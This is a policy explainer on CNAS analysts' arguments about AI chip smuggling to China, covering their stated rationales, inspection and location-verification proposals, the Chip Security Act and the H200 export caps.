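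Their endnotes cite people who worry about such systems regardless of who builds them, including Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has written about a future in which thousands of people could release new pandemics, and Dario Amodei, in his testimony to a Senate hearing on principles for regulating AI. Amodei's company builds these systems, so this part of the argument would apply to American developers too, although Fist and Grunewald don't draw that conclusion.

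They reasoned that developing a frontier model takes thousands or tens of thousands of chips, and that China would need enough for several laboratories to keep pace with the United States. If enforcement held smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, China would struggle to develop and deploy leading general-purpose models. Even if more chips got through, enforcement would make smuggling more expensive, and China would have to spend more to keep up. Ideally, the number of chips smuggled each year would be well below what a single laboratory needs.

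The dangers explain why the models matter, but the number of chips comes mostly from the race. To connect the two, Fist and Grunewald would need to explain why a model that can help make a pathogen is worse in a Chinese laboratory than in an American one, and they never do. Possible answers include weaker safeguards and a hostile government, but these lead to different policies. The first would be a reason to control any careless laboratory, and the second only China's.

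The ceiling fits the safety rationale slightly better than the competition one. By the papers' reasoning, China needs several laboratories' worth of chips to keep pace, so a limit in the thousands might be enough to protect the American lead. A limit below the needs of even one laboratory makes more sense if a single dangerous model would do serious harm. The inference is weak, because anyone who wants a lead would also welcome a bigger one.

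A few hundred chips is very little for training a frontier model. At the speed of an H100, 500 chips would need more than six years to do the 10^26 calculations of a large training run. But the ceiling applies to each year separately, and chips keep working for years. At 500 a year, China would have 2,500 after five years, about as many as in the Malaysian order, and those could finish the run in 15 months of nonstop use.

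Fist and Grunewald's proposed measures could not have enforced such a limit. Their inspection scheme would check a random sample of exported chips and was designed to detect the loss of 10,000, about the number in a large training cluster. With a million chips abroad, 229 inspections would give 90 per cent confidence of detecting a loss that large. By the same formula, detecting a loss of 100 would take about 23,000 inspections. They also suggested that BIS could exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer, although a small group adapting a stolen model might need no more than that. The limit was an aspiration, and in practice they aimed to stop China from assembling enough chips for a leading laboratory.

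Still, the danger from buyers outside China influenced which measures they chose. They ranked each idea partly on whether it would work anywhere, because Russia or terrorist and criminal groups might also get chips. They introduced their recommendations by describing AI "both as a source of national power and national security risk", which balances the two reasons as evenly as anything in the smuggling papers.

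### The comment to BIS

In February 2024, CNAS staff and their co-authors responded to the rule that had banned the A800 and H800. In CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), they took their list of dangers from BIS: Chinese military modernisation, high-tech surveillance, weapons of mass destruction, and advanced weapons, a category that included cyberattacks. They asked BIS for an explicit strategy, so that its rules on chipmaking machines, AI chips, supercomputers, rented computing and AI models would serve the same goals.

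They also wrote that a leading specialised model, such as one that writes code or predicts protein sequences, takes only tens or hundreds of controlled chips, and that its developer could often make do with gaming GPUs. The ceiling is in the same range, so China could still train specialised models for biology or hacking with only a few hundred smuggled chips a year. The ceiling therefore addresses the danger from general-purpose systems but does little about specialised ones, which they expected to become more relevant to the weapons on BIS's list.

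The comment is weak evidence of what its writers wanted, because they were judging BIS's rules against BIS's own aims. But it shows that in early 2024 they took biological and cyberattack hazards seriously enough to ask how many chips each required.

### The June 2025 paper

By June 2025 Grunewald and Fist had much more evidence of smuggling, but they no longer asked how much would be too much. The median estimate for 2024 was at least 140 times the ceiling they had set less than two years before, which they did not mention. They open their paper with the claim that smuggling has probably undermined American attempts to restrict China's access to advanced AI. CNAS made the same claim in its press release, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025). Neither text explains what China might do with that access.

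Grunewald and Fist are more specific in two passages. When discussing how hard it is for BIS to find out who ends up with the chips, they call state-backed military and intelligence projects in China the controls' "intended targets". In their conclusion, they call for action "to protect America's compute advantage over the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). If America's position in AI were secure, its compute advantage would need less protection, but the concern about military projects would remain. Neither reason would apply to an American company that trained the same models.

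The papers do not name a biological, chemical or cyber danger from AI, or mention a system escaping human control, anywhere in their main text or appendices. The word "biosecurity" appears there once, in the name of a US intelligence centre that they cite for its experience in hindering the spread of weapons. North Korea's nuclear programme and enriched uranium come up in similar comparisons.

Their discussion of DeepSeek shows that they were now worried about the strength of a Chinese competitor. Many commentators had taken the company's success as a sign that the controls had failed. Grunewald and Fist replied that DeepSeek had bought its H800s before October 2023, that those chips were only 10 to 30 per cent less powerful than the versions on sale elsewhere, and that better chips would have made its models more capable still. They quoted its founder, who had said that the problem was the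 bans on advanced chips, never money. DeepSeek had published both models for anyone to download, so an author worried about criminals and rogue states might also have asked what the models could help people do.

Grunewald and Fist are still concerned about more than China. They mention a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, had reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. They want rewards for whistleblowers to cover violations of any export control, which would help to keep American technology from Russia and Iran as well as China. But these are all hostile governments, and Grunewald and Fist do not mention the terrorist and criminal groups that appear in the 2023 paper.

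### CNAS's programmes and funders

The 2025 paper has more about safety in its opening pages than in its argument. Like the 2023 paper, it includes a description of CNAS's AI Safety and Stability Project, whose work includes "anticipating and mitigating catastrophic AI failures". The project also covers the Defense Department's testing of AI, decision-making in China and Russia, and compute governance (using control over computing power to influence how people develop AI). Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI, supported both papers.

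CNAS hardly changed its description of the safety project between 2023 and 2025, but it rewrote the one for its Technology and National Security programme. In 2023 the programme's stated purpose was to explore the policy challenges of emerging technologies. In 2025 it was to help policymakers "responsibly win and manage the great power competition with China". That description now appears on the same page as the safety project's, which is about preventing disasters.

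The safety project's name on a smuggling paper suggests that somebody at CNAS thought smuggling was relevant to catastrophic risk, probably through compute governance. Like the newsletter's introduction, the name is weak evidence of the authors' reasons. CNAS also says it keeps sole editorial control over its publications.

Chip and AI companies give money to CNAS too. In January 2026, the supporter list on CNAS's website still covered October 2022 to September 2023. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 or more, the top band. Google's charitable arm gave between $250,000 and $499,999. Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft and the chip companies Qualcomm and SK hynix each gave between $100,000 and $249,999. Intel and the Semiconductor Industry Association each gave between $50,000 and $99,999, and Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, gave between $25,000 and $49,999. Nvidia, AMD,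 OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list.

The five chip-industry donors gave between $325,000 and $750,000 in total, based on their donation bands. Their interests differ from those of the cloud companies. SK hynix sells memory for AI chips and can lose business when exports shrink, while Microsoft and Amazon buy the chips and may find them easier to get if fewer go abroad. Donations from the two groups therefore don't point towards any one position on export controls. The list also ends a few weeks before the first CNAS smuggling paper came out, so it doesn't show who donated in 2025.

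### Why the stated reasons changed

The two CNAS papers may differ because the authors changed their minds about the dangers, adapted to a new administration, or simply asked a narrower question.

The least supported explanation is that Grunewald and Fist changed their minds. In 2025 they cited their 2023 paper for its forecast and its proposal to track chips, and they withdrew nothing. Both papers had the same safety project and funder. Fist's main job had changed from a fellowship at CNAS to running emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, another think tank. A new employer can change what an author emphasises, but nothing in the 2025 paper suggests that he thought AI had become less dangerous.

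The new administration is a better explanation. From January 2025 the officials reading the paper worked for a president who talked about AI mainly as a contest to win. Grunewald and Fist asked Congress to grant the White House's budget request for BIS, and they endorsed a Republican senator's bill to reward whistleblowers. An appeal to "America's compute advantage" was more useful with those readers than a warning about pathogens. The rewritten programme description also fits this explanation, although CNAS could have rewritten it at any time in the 20 months between the papers.

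But the same suspicion applies to the 2023 paper. A week before it came out, BIS had listed weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks among its reasons for the new rule, so anyone who wanted officials to listen had good reason to mention them. Grunewald did not simply borrow these dangers from the rule, because he had already raised similar ones in the study for his own institute. There is less evidence of what Fist thought independently.

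The dates in the endnotes also suggest that the new administration is not the full explanation. Grunewald and Fist record that they consulted sources on penalties, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies on 9 and 10 September 2024, so they had begun research for a paper about enforcement two months before the presidential election. The 2023 paper had a section on how many smuggled chips were too many, which began its answer with the dangers of AI. In 2025 Grunewald and Fist asked how many chips were getting through, why smuggling happened and how to stop it, questions they could answer without saying what a Chinese laboratory might build.

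The narrower question therefore explains most of what is missing. It doesn't explain why the reason they did give was the compute advantage, when a sentence about dangerous capabilities would have been no longer. They may have chosen it for the new readership, or the phrase may just have been a convenient way to end a paper about China. A draft from the autumn of 2024 would help to settle this, because if the phrase was already there, they did not write it for the Trump administration.

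## How would the CNAS enforcement proposals work, and how much smuggling would they catch?

To stop chip smuggling, Fist and Grunewald proposed in 2023 that BIS keep a register of exported chips and inspect a random sample. In 2025, when they thought smuggling was much larger, they added proposals involving chip companies, intelligence agencies, informants and Congress. Some of these measures could detect only the loss of thousands of chips, which matters mainly to the American lead. Others could also catch small sales, which matter if the concern is terrorists or criminal gangs.

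### A register of chips and random inspections

BIS has no reliable record of where exported chips are supposed to be, so it can't tell when one has gone missing. To create that record, CNAS's 2023 paper proposes that exporters report their sales as a condition of a licence that BIS would normally grant, and that later owners report chips they resell, destroy or lose. Every two weeks BIS would then pick serial numbers at random and order the owners to post those chips to one of 30 US trade offices abroad. Staff there would scan the number, look for tampering, check where the parcel came from and return the chip within a day or two. An owner who failed to send a chip could face an investigation, a visit or a temporary ban on buying more.

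The deadline has to be too short for an owner to bring the chip back from China or Russia unnoticed. This is harder to ensure for chips in Shenzhen, a few hours by air from Malaysia. Even so, a smuggler would have to find one particular chip, pull it out of a server and carry it over two borders, and repeat this whenever BIS picked another.

The number of inspections follows from a short calculation. Suppose there are S chips on the register and N of them have been smuggled. A chip picked at random is where it should be with probability 1 − N/S. If BIS inspects n chips, the chance that it finds nothing wrong is (1 − N/S)^n, treating each pick as independent, which is accurate enough when inspectors check a small part of the stock. BIS wants that chance to be no higher than 1 − p, where p is the confidence it needs of catching at least one missing chip. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms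 gives:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

If a million chips are abroad and 10,000 of them are missing, as in the 2023 paper's figures, a 90 per cent chance of selecting at least one missing chip requires n = ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) = −2.303 / −0.01005, or 229 random inspections. To have that chance in every six-month period, BIS would need about 460 inspections a year, covering roughly one chip in 2,000.

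When the loss N is a small part of the stock S, the same formula gives about 2.3 × S/N, so the work grows tenfold if the loss is a tenth as large or the stock is ten times larger.

| Smuggled chips to detect in six months | Inspections per six months, 1 million chips abroad | Inspections per year, 1 million chips abroad | Inspections per year, 10 million chips abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 229 | 460 | 4,600 |
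| 1,000 | 2,300 | 4,600 | 46,000 |
| 100 | 23,000 | 46,000 | 460,000 |

Inspecting 229 chips every six months could not have enforced the paper's ideal ceiling of tens or hundreds of smuggled chips a year, but it would easily have detected smuggling on the scale CNAS later estimated. If 140,000 out of a million chips had been smuggled, 229 inspections would have caught about 32 of them. The chance of detecting the Malaysian order of 2,400 chips in a given half-year would have been only 42 per cent, and the chance of detecting the 400 GPUs in the Florida case about 9 per cent.

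BIS could do many more inspections for little more money. Fist and Grunewald put the cost at $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000, because nearly all of it is salaries for 33 people and each extra inspection costs about $200. Those staff could handle 30,000 inspections a year, which they thought would be enough for the rest of the decade as the stock grew. If BIS had used all of that capacity while there were only a million chips abroad, it could have detected a loss of about 150 chips in six months, which is about the best the program could do. With 10 million abroad, the smallest loss it could detect with the same number of inspections would be about 1,500.

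Innocent errors in the register are a harder problem than the cost of inspections. If 100 chips in a million are smuggled, that is one in 10,000, and few registers are that accurate. If one entry in 1,000 is wrong because somebody scrapped a broken chip or mistyped a number, 23,000 inspections would find about 23 harmless discrepancies and two or three caused by smuggling, and BIS would have to investigate all of them. It could reduce the work by concentrating on risky owners, as the paper suggests. Detecting that 100 chips are missing from 100,000 held by such owners takes 2,300 inspections, but this only helps if BIS can identify those owners.

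Data centres might object to posting working chips to BIS, but the paper argues that they already replace far more because of breakdowns. It estimates that about 100 of every 2,000 such chips (5 per cent) fail each year, whereas BIS would ask for one. BIS would also keep 100 spare chips to lend to smaller owners.

Inspectors would notice a missing chip wherever it had gone, so the scheme would apply equally to chips smuggled to Russia or to a criminal group. It might exempt very small purchases.

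In 2023, Fist and Grunewald proposed two other ways to find smugglers. They wanted BIS to consider requiring licences for very large orders. BIS would normally grant these licences if the seller had checked the customer, for example by visiting its data centre. They also wanted nine governments, including those of Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, to run their own checks on who was using the chips, since BIS did only about 1,000 end-use checks across all goods in 2021. The licence requirement was aimed at bulk smuggling through cloud companies, so it would do little about small buyers.

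### Customer checks and transfer notices

The 2025 paper starts with the companies that sell the chips. Under current law, an exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil fines without proving that a company knew about a violation, but is reportedly reluctant to do so. Grunewald and Fist conclude that sellers have good reason to learn as little as possible about who ends up with their chips.

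Under the CNAS proposals, Nvidia and its distributors would do more than the law requires. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, has described steps that some members took to keep chips out of Russia. These include checking customers' addresses, banning resale by contract, auditing distributors' sales and letting employees report suspicions anonymously. Nvidia sells an estimated 80 to 95 per cent of all AI chips, so it could refuse to supply distributors that didn't do the same. The checks would be voluntary, but companies would give their plans to BIS in confidence, and BIS would periodically verify that they were following them.

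Grunewald and Fist answer the objection about cost by pointing to Nvidia's $30 billion profit in its 2024 financial year. They add that demand in the United States was so strong that Nvidia could drop a doubtful customer in Asia and sell the chips at home. This second argument would weaken if supply caught up with demand.

Better checks would stop careless smugglers and make careful ones spend more. The Malaysian buyer had prepared for this kind of scrutiny, and prosecutors allege that the Super Micro conspirators had too. Screening can work against any suspicious customer, whether Chinese or not. But Grunewald and Fist propose it only for substantial purchases, so a small group buying a few cards would not be screened.

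Their next proposal is a scaled-down version of the 2023 register. Anyone who moved more than 100 controlled items to a foreign place or owner, or between foreign owners, would have to notify BIS within a month on a standard form, and BIS would keep the notices in a database. BIS could do this under its existing powers and budget. Large sellers mostly have the information already, and small distributors make few enough sales to fill in the forms by hand. An owner who failed to report would violate US export rules and could be placed on the Entity List, the government's trade blacklist.

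Carrying out that threat can take a long time. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the list on 23 November 2026, as Lau and colleagues record, about two years after US officials began looking into Megaspeed.

The threshold of 100 is better suited to protecting the lead than to preventing small sales. It applies to an export category that includes computers containing AI chips, so if BIS counted whole servers, a shipment of 800 GPUs could go unreported. If BIS counted individual chips, smugglers could still split their orders to stay below the threshold. CNAS assumed in its model that vendors in China sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month. If that range describes the spread among vendors, and their sales are distributed symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, about two in five sell fewer than 100 chips a month, and together they account for less than a tenth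 of the chips sold. The rule would therefore cover most of the volume but miss many of the dealers that a small group might buy from.

A smuggler could also file an accurate notice when the chips reached Malaysia and no notice when they left. BIS would then have a record that the chips were in Malaysia, which would help only if someone checked whether they were still there.

### Checking a chip's location by timing its replies

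Location verification would do that checking automatically. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a short message, known as a ping, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, the large island off China's southern coast, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds isn't in a Chinese data centre.

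Congestion and indirect cable routes can only add to the delay, so a fast reply shows that a chip is not in China, but a slow one doesn't show where it is. The method is harder to use in places near China, such as Taiwan and northern Vietnam, because the server would have to be close to the chip and the time limit would have to be about a millisecond.

Each chip would also sign its replies with a secret key stored inside it, so that another computer in Singapore could not answer for it. Grunewald and Fist think chip designers could add this feature to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware. Owners abroad would have to prove a chip's location within a month of shipping and then at regular intervals. BIS could begin now by making these location checks a condition of export licences.

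The regular checks matter more than the first one, because the chips in the Malaysian order spent some weeks in a real data centre before leaving for China and might have passed a single check then.

Location verification would cover every chip instead of a sample, so unlike the inspections, it would not need many more checks to detect smaller losses. This makes it the only proposal that could plausibly enforce a ceiling of tens or hundreds of smuggled chips, but those chips would again be hard to distinguish from chips that failed their checks for innocent reasons. If 1 per cent of a million chips were offline or out of date when their check was due, 10,000 would fail to reply. A shell company whose 2,400 chips all stopped replying in the same week would stand out, but fifty missing chips spread among ten customers would not unless somebody followed up every failure.

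Smugglers could try to defeat the system by copying a chip's secret key to a computer in Malaysia, which could then answer promptly on the chip's behalf. How hard that would be depends on how well the designer has protected the key. Switching off the feature would be simpler but less effective, because investigators look for chips that stop replying.

Location checks would help keep chips out of any banned country, including Russia and Iran, but they would not reveal who was using a chip in a permitted country. A criminal group with servers in Malaysia would pass every check, and so would a Malaysian data centre that rented its chips to a Chinese company.

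### Intelligence, money and informants

Grunewald and Fist also want American intelligence agencies to map smuggling networks, estimate how many chips go through each country and warn BIS of shipments about to leave. BIS already has a unit that receives intelligence, but it mainly reviews licence applications, so it learns little about smugglers, who don't apply for licences. Grunewald and Fist propose that the director of national intelligence make export enforcement a top priority, and that the agencies and BIS set up a joint team.

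It is impossible to say how much smuggling this would stop. Agencies with limited staff would probably pursue the biggest networks, which suits the competition rationale. But they also look for terrorists and weapons smugglers, so they are the most likely of the bodies involved to recognise a small buyer as dangerous. Whether they did would depend on what the government told them to look for, and the paper proposes only that they look for smuggling to China.

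BIS had an enforcement budget of only $55 million in 2024, and one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald and Fist estimate that AI chip smugglers can spend more than 15 times as much on smuggling as BIS can on stopping it. They asked Congress to approve the White House's request for $313 million for BIS in the 2026 financial year, up from $191 million. That increase of $122 million is more than double the $57 million a year they had wanted in 2023, which included $10 million to $12 million for the inspection scheme.

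They argue that the extra $122 million would pay for itself if it led to fines for only 2,100 smuggled H100s a year, less than 2 per cent of the number they estimate were smuggled in 2024. This implies a fine of about $58,000 per chip. That is reasonable for a company with assets the US government can reach, such as the hard drive maker Seagate, which BIS fined $300 million in 2023 for sales to Huawei, but much less so for a shell company in Kuala Lumpur that cost a few thousand dollars to set up. Still, a former BIS official said that the bureau spent 100 per cent of its time on Russia, another 100 per cent on China and another 100 per cent on everything else, and a larger BIS would be better at enforcing every export control.

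Rewards for informants would cost the government little, because they would come out of the fines. Grunewald and Fist would copy the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which gives people who report violations 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty. Since starting its programme in 2010, the Commission has paid over $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million each. Grunewald and Fist think several smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to a penalty of more than $200 million. A $200 million penalty would bring an informant between $20 million and $60 million, which would give brokers and warehouse managers a strong incentive to report smuggling. Foreigners could also claim rewards, and the law would protect informants in the United States from retaliation by their employers.

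They also want Congress to allow private lawsuits over export violations. Under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, a private person can bring a "qui tam" suit on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. Such suits brought in about 90 per cent of the $2.2 billion recovered under the act in 2022. For exports, the Justice Department could take over a case or let the individual continue alone. Private suits would help when officials were too busy to act on good evidence.

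Both ideas have the same weakness as the budget argument, since a share of a fine is worth nothing if nobody can collect the fine. They would work best on insiders at established server makers and distributors, where most of the chips start out.

The rewards would also serve the safety rationale better than the transfer notices would, because Grunewald and Fist want them to cover violations of any export rule, whoever the buyer is. They suggest a floor of $1 million, so that reports of trivial violations don't overwhelm BIS. If the floor applied to the penalty, then at $58,000 a chip, a sale of about 17 chips would reach it. In principle, someone who knew that a militant group had bought three servers would have as much reason to report it as someone who knew that the same servers had been shipped to Shenzhen.

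### What Congress and Nvidia have adopted

By early December 2026, the location proposal was closest to becoming law. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, a month before the second CNAS paper. The original Senate text would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

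In June its sponsor offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) gives the department a year instead of 180 days and a much wider choice of methods. The department can require timing checks through trusted servers, periodic audits at the customer's site, or written assurances from an American company that it still controls the chips. The methods may vary by region and company.

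Allowing either audits or timing checks could remove much of the benefit, because exporters would probably choose whichever was more convenient. The alleged dummy servers were meant to defeat checks like an audit every few months, while timing checks would be much harder to fool. The Commerce Department would decide in the final rule which checks to accept.

Other parts of the June text are closer to the 2023 CNAS paper. The department may, but does not have to, keep a record of the location and current user of each controlled chip abroad and require sellers to supply the information. This amounts to the register that Fist and Grunewald wanted. The department may also choose to require companies to tell BIS when a chip fails its check.

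The text omits several protections that someone worried about dangerous capabilities might want. It excludes chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, although CNAS staff had warned in 2024 that developers of specialised models could often make do with gaming GPUs. It also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, so a shell company in Florida that bought servers as a domestic customer would face no check before shipping them abroad. The department may waive the requirements if they place an "undue burden" on American competitiveness. It must also advise Congress on whether to relax export controls for countries whose chips have the security features. Relaxing the controls could put more chips abroad, though their locations would be better known.

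Supporters have mostly defended the act as a way to stay ahead of China and keep chips from its army. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Brian Mast said it was "about winning the AI Arms Race". The June text also requires a yearly report on how the People's Liberation Army's missile force uses AI. But its banned destinations include every country under a US arms embargo, so the checks would cover more countries than its supporters' reasons require.

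The industry's main objection was that the technology might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a sponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions along the lines of "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account.

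Nvidia's products support Foster's recollection, which would be thin evidence alone. In December 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips, and confirmed that the tool could show which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026, days before Jensen Huang testified to Congress, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the tool for US government audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That shows the idea works at some scale, but it is fewer chips than Megaspeed alone is reported to have imported, and the new requirement does not cover every kind of customer.

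Cost seems a smaller obstacle than feasibility. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that timing checks were the cheapest of the permitted methods, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). MIT Technology Review judged them the hardest to evade as well.

Security is a more serious worry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would give attackers a new way into systems that run on American chips, including those of allies. Grunewald and Fist reply that owners would choose when to run the check and that it would not give the chip designer access to any other data. This answers the privacy objection better than the security one, because an attacker could exploit flaws in the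 code regardless of what data the designer was meant to see. The June text doesn't direct the department to require a remote off switch, location checks that need hardware changes, or anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. It doesn't forbid them either, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged, so the risk depends partly on the final rule. Without an off switch, the government could learn that a chip was in China but have no way to stop it working.

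Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the final approval needed to attach the act to the defence bill on 3 December 2026. Her sources said that the three chip bills had changed little in the negotiations. She describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the act still seems to allow a choice of methods. Congress still had to pass the defence bill. If the June timetable also survived, the rule would be due about a year after the president signed the bill.

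Rewards for informants have made less progress. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create such rewards at BIS, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*. The act was not among the three chip bills that leaders agreed to attach to the defence bill.

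Foster wants to go further than any of the CNAS proposals. He has said that next year he will introduce a bill to require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and the processor would have to verify the licence before connecting. Smuggled chips might then be worth very little in China or to a criminal gang. But a system that can prevent a chip from working is much more attractive to attackers than one that reports its location. The June text of the Chip Security Act did not require a remote off switch.

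## Why do CNAS analysts oppose selling advanced chips to China?

Catching smugglers achieves little if the US government licenses the same chips for sale. Since the summer of 2025, the Trump administration has agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20 and then the much faster H200. CNAS analysts objected both times. Janet Egan, deputy director of its technology programme, has made the fullest case against the sales. She thinks a country with more compute improves its AI faster, so selling chips to a rival gives away an advantage that would otherwise grow.

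### A lead that feeds itself

Egan argued in CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) that with more chips, a country's developers can train bigger models, improve them after training and run them for more users. Researchers can also try more experiments, which is how they find better training methods. These methods get more out of every chip the country already owns, so the next round of models and experiments starts from a stronger position. A rival with fewer chips learns less in each round. Egan expected the gap between the United States and China to widen if technical trends held and the controls kept hindering Chinese developers.

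Egan did not think that DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, had made chips less important. She argued that advancing the frontier still takes exponentially more compute, even though the cost of matching an older model keeps falling.

The record since then doesn't clearly show a compounding lead. R1 came out just over four months after the OpenAI model it roughly equalled. Seventeen months later, Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary hostile to the controls, still put Chinese models "several months" behind. This is only weak evidence against Egan, because Chinese developers also used smuggled and rented chips and could learn from the outputs of American models. The same commentary attributes the lag to the compute shortage the controls caused, so at least one critic accepts that they slowed China down.

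Egan supported selling American chips widely to friendly countries, which she hoped would crowd out Chinese suppliers. She backed the administration's deal with the United Arab Emirates, which was to allow imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, provided that safeguards kept the Gulf states from overtaking the United States. She also warned that restrictions alone would not preserve the American lead, because American data centres were short of electricity, allies resented the rules, and China had put close to $100 billion into a state fund for its chip industry. Her objection to selling to China therefore depends on the buyer, as one would expect if her reason is competition.

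### How many chips the H200 rule allows

In January 2026 Egan and her colleague James Sanders applied this reasoning to the H200 in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy*. The new BIS rule capped sales of each type of chip to China at half the number sold in the United States. President Trump then put a 25 per cent import tariff on two of the chips it covered, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Every chip bound for China must go to an American laboratory for testing, so the government can collect the tariff when the chip enters the United States. Egan and Sanders suggest that this may be a way round the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

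They expected the government to license only the two chips on which it would collect the fee. To find the cap, they started from Epoch AI's sales data:

- Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s worldwide by the end of 2025.
- About 85 per cent went to American customers, or 1.7 million.
- Half of that is 850,000.
- AMD's chip adds the equivalent of 97,000 H200s worldwide, so by the same steps China could buy another 41,000.

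The total is about 890,000 H200-equivalents and would stay near that level, because American buyers had largely moved on to newer chips and the US total that determines the cap had stopped growing. If the administration also licensed the H100 and the other chips the rule newly allowed, China could import 2.3 million.

For comparison, Egan and Sanders estimated that China would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, the average of two forecasts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expected Huawei to make 300,000 Ascend 910C chips, while Bloomberg expected 600,000 and another 100,000 of a newer model, the 910D. An H200 is about 32 per cent faster than a 910C, so each 910C counts as roughly 0.76 of an H200. Egan and Sanders assumed that the 910D matches the H100, which puts the forecasts at about 227,000 and 555,000 H200s. The cap is 2.3 times the average, 3.9 times the lower forecast and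 1.6 times the higher one.

The comparison also sets a one-off cap against a single year of Chinese output, and at the 2026 rate Chinese factories would match the cap in a little over two years. Still, Egan and Sanders estimate that 890,000 H200s would provide twice the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre and nearly as much as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Running together at full speed, the chips would finish a training run of 10^26 calculations in about 31 hours, though no single Chinese company would have all of them.

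### What happens if American compute triples

Egan and Sanders concede that a fixed quantity of chip exports to China matters less over time. If American compute keeps tripling every year and exports stay the same, the American lead will grow despite the sales. They say this would reduce the harm to national security but not remove it.

*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) puts the current American advantage in compute at roughly ten to one. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute, about a third of China's total, implies that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An H200 has the same raw speed as an H100, so each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. Suppose, for example, that China starts with 2 million, the United States has 20 million, and China makes 390,000 more in the following year.

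| | United States, millions | China, millions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 2.0 | 10 to 1 |
| Immediately after China buys the full 890,000 | 20 | 2.9 | 7 to 1 |
| One year later, with no sales | 60 | 2.4 | 25 to 1 |
| One year later, with the full sales | 60 | 3.3 | 18 to 1 |

After one year, the sales would leave the United States with a much smaller lead than it would otherwise have, though still a larger one than before. That depends on American compute tripling. To keep a ten-to-one lead over China, American compute would have to grow by 64 per cent with the sales, but only 20 per cent without them. An electricity shortage could plausibly hold growth below 64 per cent, but would be less likely to hold it below 20 per cent.

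Egan and Sanders worry more that the H200 rule will become a model for Blackwell chips. The H200 cap is nearly fixed only because Americans now buy few H200s. They still buy many Blackwells, so a Blackwell cap would rise with every American order. If the 40 million H100-equivalents that the United States adds in the example were all Blackwells, China could buy 20 million, and the ratio would fall below three to one. Egan and Sanders call this a "quantum leap" for China's AI capacity. In December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to include an 18-month ban on such sales in the annual defence act, which suggests they took the risk seriously.

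### Why they doubt the safeguards

Egan and Sanders regard the conditions BIS attached to the sales as "almost entirely unenforceable". Exporters must certify that no military or blacklisted user will get access to the chips, but a front company can buy them, and any owner can pass them on once they are in China. In late 2024 researchers found that Huawei had probably used a company called Sophgo to obtain nearly 3 million chips from TSMC. Location verification might reveal that an H200 had moved to a military site, but not who was using it remotely.

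BIS relies on the buyer to screen customers who use the chips remotely. Egan and Sanders think it unrealistic to expect Alibaba to report a customer to the Americans against the Communist Party's wishes, because Chinese law requires companies to help the security services. Civilian and military users are also hard to separate. They cite a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won several AI contracts from the People's Liberation Army were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. They acknowledge that the Pentagon also buys AI from private companies.

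Another condition requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. TSMC makes the H200 and the better Blackwell on the same four-nanometre process and uses the same packaging lines to join each processor to its memory. TSMC's chief executive had said that its advanced capacity was about three times short of demand, and SK hynix, the largest maker of the special memory both chips need, had sold its entire output for 2026. Making an H200 for China may therefore use capacity that could have produced a Blackwell for an American buyer. *Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports the same worry among analysts, who feared that the United States would lose more compute than China gained.

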